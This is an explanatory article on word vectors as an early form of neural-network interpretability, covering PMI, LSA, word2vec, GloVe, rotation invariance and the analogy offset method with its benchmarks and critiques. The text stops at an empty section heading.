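# Word vectors as an early way to interpret neural networks: analogies, directions and measures of representational similarity

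## How word vectors are made from text

A word vector, or word embedding, is the list of numbers, usually a few hundred, by which a model represents a word. A program learns these numbers from large amounts of text by tracking which words occur near each other. In 2013 a group at Google published word2vec, a method that produces word vectors with little computation. The group noticed that some relations between words, such as that between a country and its capital, appeared as regular patterns in the arrangement of the vectors, although nobody had labelled any capitals in the training text. Word2vec is a small neural network, a model whose numerical weights are adjusted step by step during training to improve its predictions. The geometry of its vectors was therefore evidence of what a network had learned from text, which makes word vectors an early case of interpretability, the study of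 what trained networks have learned and how they work.

### The distributional hypothesis

The methods below all rest on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. Textbooks usually credit it to two linguists of the 1950s. One of them, the American Zellig Harris, argued that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution", where a word's distribution is the sum of all the environments in which it occurs. *Distributional Structure* (Harris, 1954) compares three nouns. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same sentences, except for a few about the titles themselves. "Oculist" and "lawyer" share some sentences, but "lawyer" rarely replaces "oculist" in a sentence about an eye examination. Harris used the difference between words' environments as a rough measure of their difference in meaning, and conceded that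 one could only approximate the list of a word's more common environments.

The slogan "You shall know a word by the company it keeps" comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth. In *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory, 1930–1955* (1957), he pointed out that "cows" regularly appears near "milk" and "milking", while "tigresses" and "lionesses" do not, and held that the words a word regularly appears with are part of its meaning.

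*What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) explains that Harris wanted to describe language without relying on anything outside it, whereas Firth counted the speakers, objects and events around an utterance as part of its context. A program that reads only text is much closer to Harris's approach. Brunila and LaViolette also found that the 1990s papers that introduced the first compact word vectors generally cited neither man, and that citations of Harris and Firth multiplied only after word2vec. The distributional hypothesis is a good statement of what the methods assume, but it would be an oversimplification to say that the early engineers derived their methods from it.

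### Counting neighbours

The simplest way to put the hypothesis to work is to count. A co-occurrence table has one row for each word and one column for each context word, and each cell holds the number of times the two appear near each other, say within four words on either side. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give these counts from Wikipedia:

| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
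|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1670 | 1683 | 85 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3325 | 3982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

Each row is already a word vector. In a real table it would have tens of thousands of entries, most of them zero.

Raw counts have a drawback: very common words such as "the" occur near everything, so their columns are full of large numbers that carry little information. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. It is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

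PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) · P(c)) ]

Suppose a small corpus yields 10,000 pairs of a word and a context word. "Coffee" is the word in 200 of them, "cup" is the context in 100, and the two occur together in 20. By chance they would occur together in 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2 pairs. The observed number is ten times that, so the PMI is log₂ 10, or about 3.3. Now suppose that "the" is the context in 1,000 pairs and occurs with "coffee" in 22. That is slightly more than the 20 for "cup", but chance would give 20 pairs, so the PMI is only log₂ 1.1, or about 0.14.

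PMI errs in the opposite direction, by overrating rare words. If a context word occurs only once in the corpus, next to "coffee", the number of pairs expected by chance is 0.02, so the PMI is log₂ 50, or about 5.6, which is higher than the PMI for "cup". The usual correction, described by Singh (2024) in *Natural Language Processing*, is to raise the context counts to the power 0.75 before converting them to probabilities. This slightly increases the estimated probability of rare contexts, which lowers their PMI. The same formula also replaces negative values with zero, including the minus infinity that would result for pairs that never occur.

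The rows are still very long. Latent semantic analysis (LSA), which Scott Deerwester and colleagues introduced in 1990 with whole documents as the contexts, compresses them. It approximates the table, X, as closely as possible by the product of two much thinner matrices, U for the contexts and V for the words. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) describes the standard solution, singular value decomposition, which splits X into a sum of simple patterns ordered by how much of the table each accounts for. LSA keeps only the first few hundred patterns, which leaves each word with a few hundred numbers. Because all the words are described using the same small set of patterns, two words can come out similar even when their original rows had few non-zero columns in common.

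### Learning vectors by prediction

Word2vec produces short vectors by training a network to predict context words instead of building the table. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced skip-gram, one of word2vec's two designs. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013), from the same group, added a training shortcut called negative sampling. With it, a single machine could train on more than 100 billion words in a day.

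The program moves through the text one word at a time. In the sentence "she poured hot coffee into a cup", with "coffee" as the current word and a window of two words on each side, it forms four true pairs by matching "coffee" with "poured", "hot", "into" and "a". The program draws the window size at random for each word, up to a maximum, so it trains on near neighbours more often than distant ones. Before forming pairs, it also deletes most occurrences of very frequent words. Under the rule in the second paper, a word that makes up 5 percent of the text loses about 98.6 percent of its occurrences. Goldberg and Levy (2014) point out in *word2vec Explained* that because the deletions come first, the window stretches across the gaps and takes in more distant words with more content.

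Every word has two vectors, one for when it is the current word and one for when it is a context. Goldberg and Levy offer a reason for using two. The word "dog" seldom occurs near itself, so the model should give the pair (dog, dog) a low score. The score is a dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. If each word had only one vector, the score for (dog, dog) would be the dot product of that vector with itself, which can never be negative.

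In the original form of skip-gram, the network had to assign a probability to every possible context word at every step, which required a sum over the whole vocabulary, often between 100,000 and 10 million terms. Negative sampling replaces this with the easier task of judging whether a pair, made up of a word and a context word, came from the text. If w is the vector of the current word and c the vector of the context word, the model estimates the probability that the pair came from the text as σ(c·w), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

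Real pairs alone would teach the model nothing. As Goldberg and Levy show, it could give every word and every context the same long vector, so that all dot products were around 40, and be right every time. So for each real pair the program draws k false contexts at random from the vocabulary. Mikolov and colleagues found 5 to 20 useful for small corpora and 2 to 5 enough for large ones. They drew the words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, which beat the two obvious alternatives, plain frequency and equal chances, on every task they tried. With n₁ to nₖ as the vectors of the false contexts, the loss for one real pair, which training tries to make small, is:

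Loss = −log σ(c·w) − log σ(−n₁·w) − … − log σ(−nₖ·w)

The loss is low when the word's vector has a large positive dot product with the real context's vector and large negative dot products with the false contexts' vectors.

After each pair, the program adjusts the vectors slightly to reduce the loss. *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained* (Rong, 2014) derives the rule. For each context, the error is the model's estimate minus the right answer, which is 1 for a real context and 0 for a false one. The program multiplies the error by w and a small step size, then subtracts the result from the context's vector.

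For example, suppose the vector of "coffee" is (1, 2) and the context vector of "hot" is (0.5, 0). Their dot product is 0.5, which gives an estimate of 0.62 when it should be 1. With a step size of 0.1, "hot" moves to about (0.54, 0.08), and the estimate rises to 0.67. Suppose the false context is "parliament", at (0, 0.5). Its estimate is 0.73 and should be 0, so "parliament" moves to about (−0.07, 0.35), and the estimate falls to 0.65. In the same step, the vector of "coffee" moves slightly toward "hot" and away from "parliament", to about (1.02, 1.96).

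Rong compares the result to vectors tied together with strings, each dragged back and forth by its neighbours until the positions settle. The word vectors of "coffee" and "tea" end up close because the same contexts pull on both, even though the loss doesn't compare them directly.

GloVe, which Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, proposed a year later, goes back to the table. It counts co-occurrences over the whole corpus first, and then fits vectors so that the dot product of word i and context j, plus one adjustable constant for each of them, comes close to the logarithm of their count Xᵢⱼ. The loss adds up, over all pairs that occur,

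f(Xᵢⱼ) · (wᵢ·cⱼ + aᵢ + bⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the constants and f is a weight that keeps rare pairs from counting for too much. The final vector of a word is the sum of its word vector and its context vector. The distance between GloVe and word2vec is smaller than it looks, since skip-gram with negative sampling turned out to factorise a PMI table without ever writing it down.

### Cosines, Gram matrices and rotation

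To compare two words one compares their vectors, and the plain dot product is a poor tool for it. In the Wikipedia counts above, the dot product of "cherry" and "strawberry" is 27,004 and that of "cherry" and "digital" is 19,879, which hardly separates a fruit from an adjective for electronics. The trouble is length: "digital" has far larger counts than "strawberry". Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, which leaves the cosine of the angle between them:

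cos(x, y) = x·y / (|x| |y|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. On the same counts, it is 0.97 for "cherry" and "strawberry", 0.02 for "cherry" and "digital", and 0.996 for "digital" and "information".

A representation is the set of vectors that a model assigns to a fixed list of inputs, here words. It is written as a matrix X with one row per input. The Gram matrix, XXᵀ, contains the dot products between all pairs of rows. Its diagonal holds the squared lengths of the vectors, so the Gram matrix is enough to calculate every cosine and distance between them.

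Each column in the co-occurrence table has a fixed meaning. For example, the fourth number in the row for "cherry" is the count for "pie". The individual numbers in a learned vector have no such fixed meaning, because rotating all the vectors together changes the numbers without changing anything the model computes.

A rotation is a matrix Q with QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. (Mirror images satisfy the same equation, and the argument covers them too.) Apply Q to two vectors x and y, and their dot product becomes

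(Qx)·(Qy) = xᵀQᵀQy = xᵀy = x·y

Rotating a set of vectors changes their coordinates but not their dot products. For example, x = (1, 2) and y = (3, 1) have dot product 5. A quarter turn sends them to (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), whose dot product is still 2 + 3 = 5. The same holds for every pair, so the Gram matrix is unchanged. LSA, skip-gram and GloVe use the vectors only through dot products between words and contexts, so applying the same rotation to both sets leaves the loss unchanged. The training objective therefore does not determine the axes. If the seventeenth coordinate is high for animals, a rotated solution with the same loss could spread that pattern over all the coordinates.

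Carrington and colleagues point out that the loss also stays the same if one doubles the first coordinate of every word vector and halves the first coordinate of every context vector. More generally, one can apply any invertible matrix to the word vectors, as long as one applies the matching inverse to the context vectors. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) contains a proof of the same fact for probabilistic models. Unlike a rotation, such a stretch changes the angles between words. Doubling the first coordinate of x and y above raises their cosine from 0.71 to 0.81. Carrington and colleagues conclude that when one set of vectors scores higher than another on a word test, much of the gap may come from an arbitrary choice among equally good solutions.

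The loss alone leaves the vectors free to be rotated or stretched, but the training procedure narrows the choice. In the skip-gram update, each vector changes by a multiple of another vector, and the multiple depends only on dot products. If all the starting vectors are rotated together and training uses the same text and random draws, every later step is therefore rotated in the same way. This isn't true of a stretch, which lengthens word vectors where it shortens context vectors, because the update adds multiples of one kind to the other. The angles between the finished vectors thus depend partly on the starting values and the update rule, but they are much less arbitrary than the axes. Some versions of the loss include a penalty on the size of the vectors, which removes the freedom to stretch and leaves only rotation.

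This is the reason to study distances, directions and whole spaces rather than single coordinates. Rotating the space doesn't change the distance between two words. A direction defined by words, such as the line from "small" to "large", rotates with the space, so each word keeps its position along that line. If two separately trained models have the same Gram matrix, they have arranged their words identically, even if no coordinate of one matches any coordinate of the other. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) also recommends interpreting structural relationships rather than coordinate values for learned vectors outside language.

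### What the geometry can reveal about a model

Researchers interpret word vectors by looking at how the vectors lie relative to one another and inferring which regularities of the text training has stored in them. This kind of interpretability doesn't involve following a computation through the network, and skip-gram has very little computation to follow. Mikolov and colleagues gave an early demonstration with the 1,000-dimensional vectors of a set of countries and their capitals. They projected the vectors onto a plane using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the points spread the most. Countries and capitals fell into an orderly arrangement, although the training had included no information about what a capital is, so the order came from the words that appear near the names in the text.

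The method limits what can be inferred from word vectors. Word2vec gives each word a single vector, so "mouse" has the same vector whether it means the animal or the computer device. The vectors also reflect how people write about things, which can differ from how things are. A pattern in the vectors is evidence that information is present, which is weaker than evidence that a larger system uses it. This distinction matters more for today's language models because they do much more computation after their first layer, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) describes as a table of similar vectors for words and pieces of words.

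At first, no one knew why the method worked as well as it did. Goldberg and Levy asked this question at the end of their derivation and answered, "Good question. We don't really know." They suggested that words with many shared contexts should end up similar, but called this explanation "very hand-wavy". Pennington and colleagues wrote in the same year that the origin of the regularities "has remained opaque".

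Before 2013, papers on word vectors mostly supported their methods by listing a few example words with their nearest neighbours, for the reader to judge by eye. Mikolov and colleagues thought this test was too easy, because almost any reasonable method will put "France" near "Italy". They wanted to know whether the vectors also captured particular relations, such as the one that links "big" to "biggest" and "small" to "smallest", so they needed questions with a single right answer.

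## Answering analogies by adding and subtracting word vectors

In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), three researchers at Microsoft, showed that word vectors could answer many analogy questions, such as "man is to woman as king is to ?", with one addition and one subtraction. They had noticed that the offset, or difference, between the vectors for "apple" and "apples" was roughly equal to the one between "car" and "cars", and that the same held for many other relations. If so, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" and adding the result to the vector for "king" should give a point near "queen".

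### The offset method

As an algorithm, the offset method has four steps:

1. Scale every word vector to length 1.
2. Compute the target, y = b + a* − a.
3. Remove the three question words, a, a* and b, from the list of possible answers.
4. Return the remaining word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to y.

The search in step 4 is necessary because usually no word is exactly at y. Step 3 affects the scores a lot because the word closest to y is often one of the question words.

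As an example with invented vectors, let "man" be (1, 0, 0), "woman" (0, 1, 0), "king" (0.6, 0, 0.8), "queen" (0, 0.6, 0.8) and "throne" (0, 0, 1), all of which have length 1. The target is king + woman − man = (−0.4, 1, 0.8). Its cosine similarity is 0.92 with "queen" and 0.60 with "throne", so the method returns "queen". Only the example pair indicates which relation is meant, since the procedure makes no explicit reference to gender or royalty.

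### A forerunner in psychology

The psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson had proposed the same rule forty years earlier, in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning* (1973), as a theory of how people reason. They treated concepts as points in a space. The ideal answer to "A is to B as C is to ?" was the point C + B − A, which forms a parallelogram with the other three. They used a three-dimensional map of 30 mammals that Nancy Henley had derived from people's ratings of how different the animals were from one another. The dimensions were roughly size, ferocity and humanness.

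Thirty-five students ranked four possible answers to each of 30 questions such as "rat is to pig as goat is to ?", for which the choices were chimpanzee, cow, rabbit and sheep. The animal nearest the ideal point received 70.9 percent of the first choices, and the farthest received 4.6 percent. In another experiment, Rumelhart and Abrahamson invented an animal, the "bof", at a point between elephant and camel, and taught it to 25 students using only analogy questions. The students then rated how different a bof was from each of the 30 real mammals. Their average ratings correlated at 0.95 with the distances on the map, and several students described the bof as camel-sized.

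Mikolov, Yih and Zweig did not cite this work. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths write in *Parallelograms revisited* that the parallelogram model had received little attention until word2vec and GloVe revived it. They tested the model against people's answers again, this time using word vectors learned from text. It predicted the most popular answers to an analogy question fairly well, but a cruder rule, choosing a word close to one of the question words, usually predicted the full range of answers better.

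People may be better at recognising good analogies than at producing them. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) collected people's ratings of about 4,000 analogies, some completed by people and some by language models. Completions that came closer to a parallelogram in GloVe's space tended to get higher ratings, but the correlation was only about 0.19, so the parallelogram accounts for a small part of the variation in ratings.

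### The MSR and Google question sets

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig wrote 8,000 questions about grammar, now usually called the MSR set after Microsoft Research. They took 100 frequent words from each of four groups (comparative adjectives, plural nouns, possessive nouns and verbs), paired each word with five random others from its group, and turned the pairs into questions such as "see is to saw as return is to ?". The answer could be any word in the vocabulary, so random guessing would get a small fraction of a percent right.

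Their vectors came from a recurrent neural network, an older and slower design than word2vec, which reads a text word by word and predicts the next word from a running summary of the previous ones. They trained it on 320 million words of broadcast news and compared it with latent semantic analysis (LSA) on the same text. These are the percentages of correct answers for vectors of different lengths:

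| Questions | LSA, 80 numbers per word | LSA, 320 | LSA, 640 | Recurrent network, 80 | Recurrent network, 320 | Recurrent network, 640 | Recurrent networks combined, 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.8 | 16.5 | 11.3 | 16.2 | 28.5 | 34.7 | 39.6 |
| Verbs | 17.4 | 20.7 | 13.8 | 30.4 | 45.0 | 54.8 | 62.2 |
| Nouns | 11.1 | 18.1 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 19.0 | 25.2 | 29.2 |
| Adjectives | 9.2 | 11.3 | 9.6 | 9.3 | 18.2 | 21.0 | 23.9 |

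The headline result is 39.6 percent against 16.5 percent, but the first figure comes from several networks combined and the second from a single LSA model. When the network and LSA each use 320 numbers per word, the network still leads by a wide margin, 28.5 percent to 16.5 percent. With 80 numbers per word, it leads only because of its results on verbs.

Mikolov had moved to Google by the time the paper appeared, and the first word2vec paper, written there, introduced a larger test. The Google set has 19,544 questions, 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic. The nine syntactic types cover grammar and word formation, such as "think" and "thinking" or "ethical" and "unethical". The five semantic types are common capitals, all capitals, currencies, American cities and their states, and male and female words such as "brother" and "sister". Four of these five are about geography, so a high semantic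 score mostly shows that the vectors answer geography questions well.

Mikolov and colleagues at Google listed word pairs by hand and combined them into questions. For example, 68 American cities and their states yielded about 2,500 questions. An answer was correct only if it matched the expected word exactly, so synonyms counted as mistakes. The researchers thought a perfect score was probably impossible, because the models had no information about how words are built.

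The test compared skip-gram with word2vec's other design, continuous bag-of-words (CBOW), which works in the opposite direction. CBOW averages the vectors of the surrounding words, four on each side in the best setting, and predicts the word in the middle. With 640 numbers per word and the same 320 million words of training text, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Semantic | Syntactic |
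|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 9 | 36 |
| Feedforward network | 23 | 53 |
| CBOW | 24 | 64 |
| Skip-gram | 55 | 59 |

The feedforward network predicts each word from a fixed number of previous words. Skip-gram's large lead on the semantic questions shrank with more data. When both designs used 1,000 numbers per word and trained on six billion words of news, skip-gram correctly answered 66.1 percent of the semantic questions and 65.1 percent of the syntactic ones, while CBOW answered 57.3 and 68.9 percent.

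Given the example "France" and "Paris", a smaller skip-gram model completed "Italy" with "Rome" and "Japan" with "Tokyo". Given "Einstein" and "scientist", it completed "Picasso" with "painter" and "Messi" with "midfielder". It wrongly completed "uranium" with "plutonium" when given "copper" and "Cu", and "France" with "tapas" when given "Japan" and "sushi". Wrong answers are usually related to the question but don't have the relation shown in the example. When Mikolov and colleagues averaged the offsets of ten example pairs instead of using one, accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points, presumably because the peculiarities of single pairs partly cancelled out.

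### The sum as three similarities

It seems odd that subtracting one word from another should mean anything. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, found a way of writing the method that makes it much less mysterious. Let x be the vector of a candidate answer. Its cosine similarity to the target is

cos(x, b + a* − a) = x·(b + a* − a) / (|x| |b + a* − a|)

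Every candidate has length 1, so |x| drops out. The length of the target is usually not 1, but it is the same for every candidate, so it has no effect on which one wins. What remains is the dot product, which splits into three parts:

x·(b + a* − a) = x·b + x·a* − x·a

For vectors of length 1, a dot product is a cosine similarity. The offset method therefore picks the word with the highest value of

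cos(x, b) + cos(x, a*) − cos(x, a)

In other words, it looks for a word that is similar to "king" and "woman" but not to "man". In the example above, "queen" scores 0.64 + 0.6 − 0 = 1.24 and "throne" scores 0.8 + 0 − 0 = 0.8. Dividing both by the target's length, 1.34, gives the earlier cosines of 0.92 and 0.60.

This form also shows that the method uses only the cosines between pairs of words. Rotating the whole space therefore doesn't change any answer, but stretching it can.

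### Why direction alone is not enough

If a relation is an offset, an analogy can also be answered by comparing offsets directly. This method picks the word x whose offset from b points most nearly the same way as the offset from a to a*, by maximising cos(x − b, a* − a). When Levy and Goldberg tried it with skip-gram vectors instead of adding and subtracting the vectors, accuracy fell from 54.0 to 9.3 percent on the MSR set and from 62.7 to 14.5 percent on the Google set.

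The direction rule ignores distance. Suppose that the offset from "man" to "woman" has length 0.5. "Queen" lies 0.5 from "king" in that direction but also 0.4 to the side, since no two offsets match perfectly. The cosine between the two offsets is then 0.78. Now suppose that "waitress" lies 1.0 from "king" in the same direction and 0.6 to the side. Its cosine is 0.86, so the direction rule chooses "waitress" over "queen". But "queen" is 0.4 from the target point, which is "king" plus the offset, while "waitress" is about 0.78 away. The additive rule chooses "queen" because, among vectors of length 1, the one with the highest cosine to the target is also the nearest to it. Levy and Goldberg note that the direction rule is likely to find female words for "king" but not necessarily royal ones.

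The direction rule does work when someone has already narrowed down the candidates. In SemEval 2012 Task 2, a shared task, a program receives a few example pairs, such as king:crown and police:badge, and ranks several dozen other pairs, such as wife:ring, by how well they fit the same relation. The words in each pair already belong together, so the program mostly has to compare directions. The direction rule was 44.8 percent accurate on this task, against 38.5 percent for the additive rule. The 2013 Microsoft paper described only the additive rule, but Levy and Goldberg learned, by rerunning the test and writing to its authors, that it had used the direction rule for its own result on this task, which beat the best previous system.

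The direction rule is also weak over an open vocabulary with models other than skip-gram. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) compared the rules on BATS, an analogy set with a wider range of relations. The direction rule did worse than addition for all thirteen models tested. GloVe scored 34.8 percent with addition and 15.2 percent with the direction rule, and OpenAI's embedding model ada-002 scored 41.2 and 23.2 percent.

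### Multiplying instead of adding

The additive rule has a weakness of its own, which Levy and Goldberg illustrated with the question "London is to England as Baghdad is to ?". The answer should be similar to England, because both are countries, similar to Baghdad, because they share a region, and dissimilar to London. The additive rule returned Mosul, a large city in Iraq. They found this error with skip-gram vectors and also with count vectors, the long rows of a co-occurrence table. The cosines for the count vectors were:

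| Candidate | England | Baghdad | London | Sum rule | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Iraq | 0.049 | 0.206 | 0.038 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

Iraq's similarity to England is more than 50% higher than Mosul's, but the absolute difference is only 0.018. Mosul's similarity to Baghdad is 0.038 higher than Iraq's, which is enough to give Mosul the higher sum. One large term can outweigh the others, even if the others are the ones that reflect the relation.

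Levy and Goldberg proposed to multiply and divide instead:

cos(x, b) · cos(x, a*) / (cos(x, a) + ε)

where ε = 0.001 prevents division by zero. A product responds to ratios, so Iraq's proportionally large lead on England now outweighs its smaller proportional deficits elsewhere, and Iraq wins. Taking logarithms shows the same thing, since the product rule adds and subtracts the logarithms of the cosines, and a logarithm magnifies differences between small numbers.

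Learned vectors can have negative cosines, which would make a product meaningless, so Levy and Goldberg replaced each cosine c with (c + 1)/2 before multiplying. But the scores they reported for this example with learned vectors, 0.736 for Iraq and 0.691 for Mosul, match the cosines without that replacement. With it, the same cosines give 0.831 for Iraq and 0.868 for Mosul, so the wrong answer, Mosul, still scores higher, and the example holds only for count vectors. This happens because the replacement moves small cosines close to 0.5, where their ratios are all near 1 and the product behaves much like a sum.

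That fits the overall scores. For this comparison, they trained skip-gram and built a co-occurrence table from the same 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. The table held PMI values, with negative ones set to zero. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Vectors | MSR, sum | MSR, product | Google, sum | Google, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 54.0 | 59.1 | 62.7 | 66.7 |
| Counts | 29.0 | 56.8 | 45.1 | 68.2 |

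The product rule raised skip-gram's scores by 4 or 5 points and the count vectors' scores by more than 20. But the gain for learned vectors depends on the test. On BATS, Mahajan and colleagues found that the rule slightly lowered word2vec's score, from 32.3 to 31.0 percent, and GloVe's, from 34.8 to 34.5 percent, and slightly raised ada-002's.

### Regularities already in the counts

More surprisingly, the count vectors in the second row of that table, scored with the product rule, answered about as many analogies as skip-gram, even though they involve no neural network and no compression. Each count vector had about 758,000 columns, most of them empty, while skip-gram used 600 numbers per word. Each column stood for a particular word at a particular position, such as "will" immediately before the word being described. Levy and Goldberg concluded that the regularities did not come from the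 training process but were "well preserved by it". On this view, "king" and "queen" differ in much the same way as "man" and "woman" because English speakers use the words that way, and skip-gram's achievement is to keep that pattern while shrinking each row more than a thousandfold.

The broad conclusion is convincing, since a relation recoverable from the raw table must have been in it. But training also seems to arrange the information in a way that simple addition can use, since the learned vectors did much better under the sum rule. The comparison also gave the counts one advantage, because their columns recorded each neighbour's position, which word2vec ignores. Position is useful for grammar. For example, "will" comes before "walk", and forms of "be" come before "walking". In later tests without positions, skip-gram led clearly on the MSR questions but only slightly on Google's.

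The two kinds of vectors also succeeded on partly different questions. Across the two sets combined, both kinds were right on 53.6 percent of the questions, only skip-gram on 11.1 percent, and only the counts on 11.6 percent. The counts were better at the capitals of the world (92.7 against 77.6 percent), while skip-gram was better at family words (76.5 against 60.1 percent) and the past tense (65.8 against 48.9 percent).

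Many of the errors repeated the same wrong word within a relation. Skip-gram wrongly answered "Fresno" 82 times on questions about cities and states, and the count vectors gave "who" as a past-tense verb 138 times. Wrong answers that came up at least ten times for one relation made up 39 percent of skip-gram's errors and 49 percent of the count vectors' errors.

Count vectors have a clear advantage for interpretation because people can read their columns. Levy and Goldberg multiplied the vectors of two words entry by entry, which leaves high values only in the contexts that both words share. For "woman" and "queen", the contexts with the highest values were names of queens, such as Estrid and Ketevan, because PMI favours rare words. Sorting the shared contexts by frequency brought up "she", "her" and common women's names. The shared contexts for "yen" and "ruble" included "banknote" and "devalue",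 and those for "Berlin" and "Canberra" included "embassy" and "consulate-general".

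## What a correct analogy answer does and does not show

The offset method returns the word closest to b + a* − a, excluding a, a* and b. If "queen" is already the closest word to "king", almost any small step away from "king" will give the right answer. A correct answer therefore does not by itself show that the vectors encode gender as a constant offset, the same step from any male word to its female counterpart.

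### Answering without the example pair

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how many of the Google questions a program could answer while ignoring part of the question. Linzen trained skip-gram on Wikipedia and a large collection of British web pages, with windows of two, five and ten words on each side, and compared the offset method with two cruder rules. One ignores a and returns the word most similar to a* and b together. The other ignores the whole example pair and returns the nearest neighbour of b. The percentages of correct answers were:

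| Window | Offset method | Ignoring a | Nearest neighbour of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 53 | 12 | 11 |
| 5 words | 60 | 31 | 24 |
| 10 words | 58 | 32 | 25 |

With the wider windows, a program could get about 40 percent of the offset method's score without using the example pair. The narrow window had the lowest accuracy, but it gives the best evidence for consistent offsets because the offset method's margin over the cruder rules was by far the largest there.

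Results also differ widely between relations, which the averages don't show. For plurals in the five-word space, the nearest neighbour of b was the right answer to 70 percent of the questions. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it, which moves away from where the plural should be, still gave the right answer to 45 percent. A high score on plurals may therefore mean only that plurals are close to their singulars, as "bananas" is to "banana".

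Linzen also let the method return the question words. The word nearest to the target was then b in 93 percent of cases and a* in 5 percent. Linzen concedes that a person answering the question would also rule out those words, but a rule that the programmer adds to the solver is not evidence about the geometry of the vectors.

Reversing the questions also tests the offset. If the offset from city to state is constant, subtracting it from the state should lead back to the city. When the city-to-state questions were reversed, accuracy fell from 69 to 17 percent. This offset can't be constant, because every city in Illinois would then need the same vector. But accuracy also fell from 90 to 53 percent for common capitals, where each country has only one. Across the relations, the changes in accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the changes in the score of the nearest-neighbour rule, which doesn't use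 the offset.

GloVe has the same weakness. In *The word analogy testing caveat* (Schluter, 2018), GloVe vectors with 300 numbers per word answered 71.9 percent of the Google questions correctly under the usual rules, which exclude the question's own words as answers, and 19.4 percent when those words were allowed. Vectors with 50 numbers per word did worse under the usual rules (46.2 percent) but better when the question's words were allowed (30.4 percent).

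### The relations that fail

The Google set covers only 14 relations, mostly grammar and geography. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) to cover more of the language. BATS has 40 relations of 50 word pairs each, with ten relations in each of four groups: inflections, word formation, relations of meaning such as synonymy, and world knowledge. The grammatical relations leave out words that belong to more than one part of speech. The other relations allow several correct answers where appropriate, such as both "mammal" and "canine" for "dog".

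A GloVe model that scored 80.4 percent on the Google set scored 28.5 percent on BATS. Gladkova and colleagues also tested vectors that they made by compressing a PMI table. These are the best and worst relations in each group for those vectors, with a three-word window:

| Group | Highest accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inflections | student:students, 71% | following:follows, 20% |
| Word formation | create:recreate, 24% | life:lifeless, 0% |
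| Word meaning | up:down, 33% | player:team, 0% |
| World knowledge | Athens:Greece, 77% | fox:den, 0% |

Accuracy was only 25 percent on actor:actress, the relation used in the "king" and "queen" example. A typical error was to complete "cherry is to red as potato is to ?" with "potatoes".

A failure on BATS has two possible explanations. The vectors may lack the information, or the offset method may be unable to get it out. To separate these, Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, tried methods that learn from 48 pairs of a relation instead of one. The simpler method averages the offsets. The other, LRCos, trains a classifier to recognise the kind of word that can be an answer, such as a capital city, and multiplies its estimate by the candidate's similarity to b. With skip-gram vectors, the percentages of correct answers were:

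| Method | Inflections | Word formation | Word meaning | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One offset | 61.0 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 26.5 |
| Average offset | 69.8 | 15.2 | 9.6 | 34.6 |
| LRCos | 87.2 | 45.6 | 15.4 | 43.6 |

The vectors evidently hold a lot of information about word formation that a single offset misses, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that a relation is absent. But LRCos finds a word of the right class near b without using an offset, so its success doesn't support the idea of a constant offset either.

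Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, tested how much offsets vary within one relation. They asked for the "re-" form of "marry" ten times, changing only the example pair. Only one pair, "apply" and "reapply", gave the right answer, "remarry". Among the other nine, "acquire" and "reacquire" gave "fiancée", "tell" and "retell" gave "betrothed", and "discover" and "rediscover" gave "marrying". Since the vectors for "marry" and "remarry" were the same each time, the differences must come from the example offsets. Rogers and colleagues doubt that a better corpus would fix this, because there is no reason for "re-" to change the contexts of every verb by exactly the same amount.

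They also found that accuracy fell as the distance between b and the right answer grew. This held for both GloVe and word2vec, and with the product rule and LRCos as well. They interpret an analogy score as reflecting how close together a space happens to place words linked by the relations that the test's makers chose. A word takes part in hundreds of relations, so its closest neighbours cannot include its partners in all of them.

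Excluding the question words can lower accuracy as well as raise it. Given "snow is to white as sugar is to ?", the method cannot give the correct answer, "white", because that word is in the question.

### Why the nearest word is usually b

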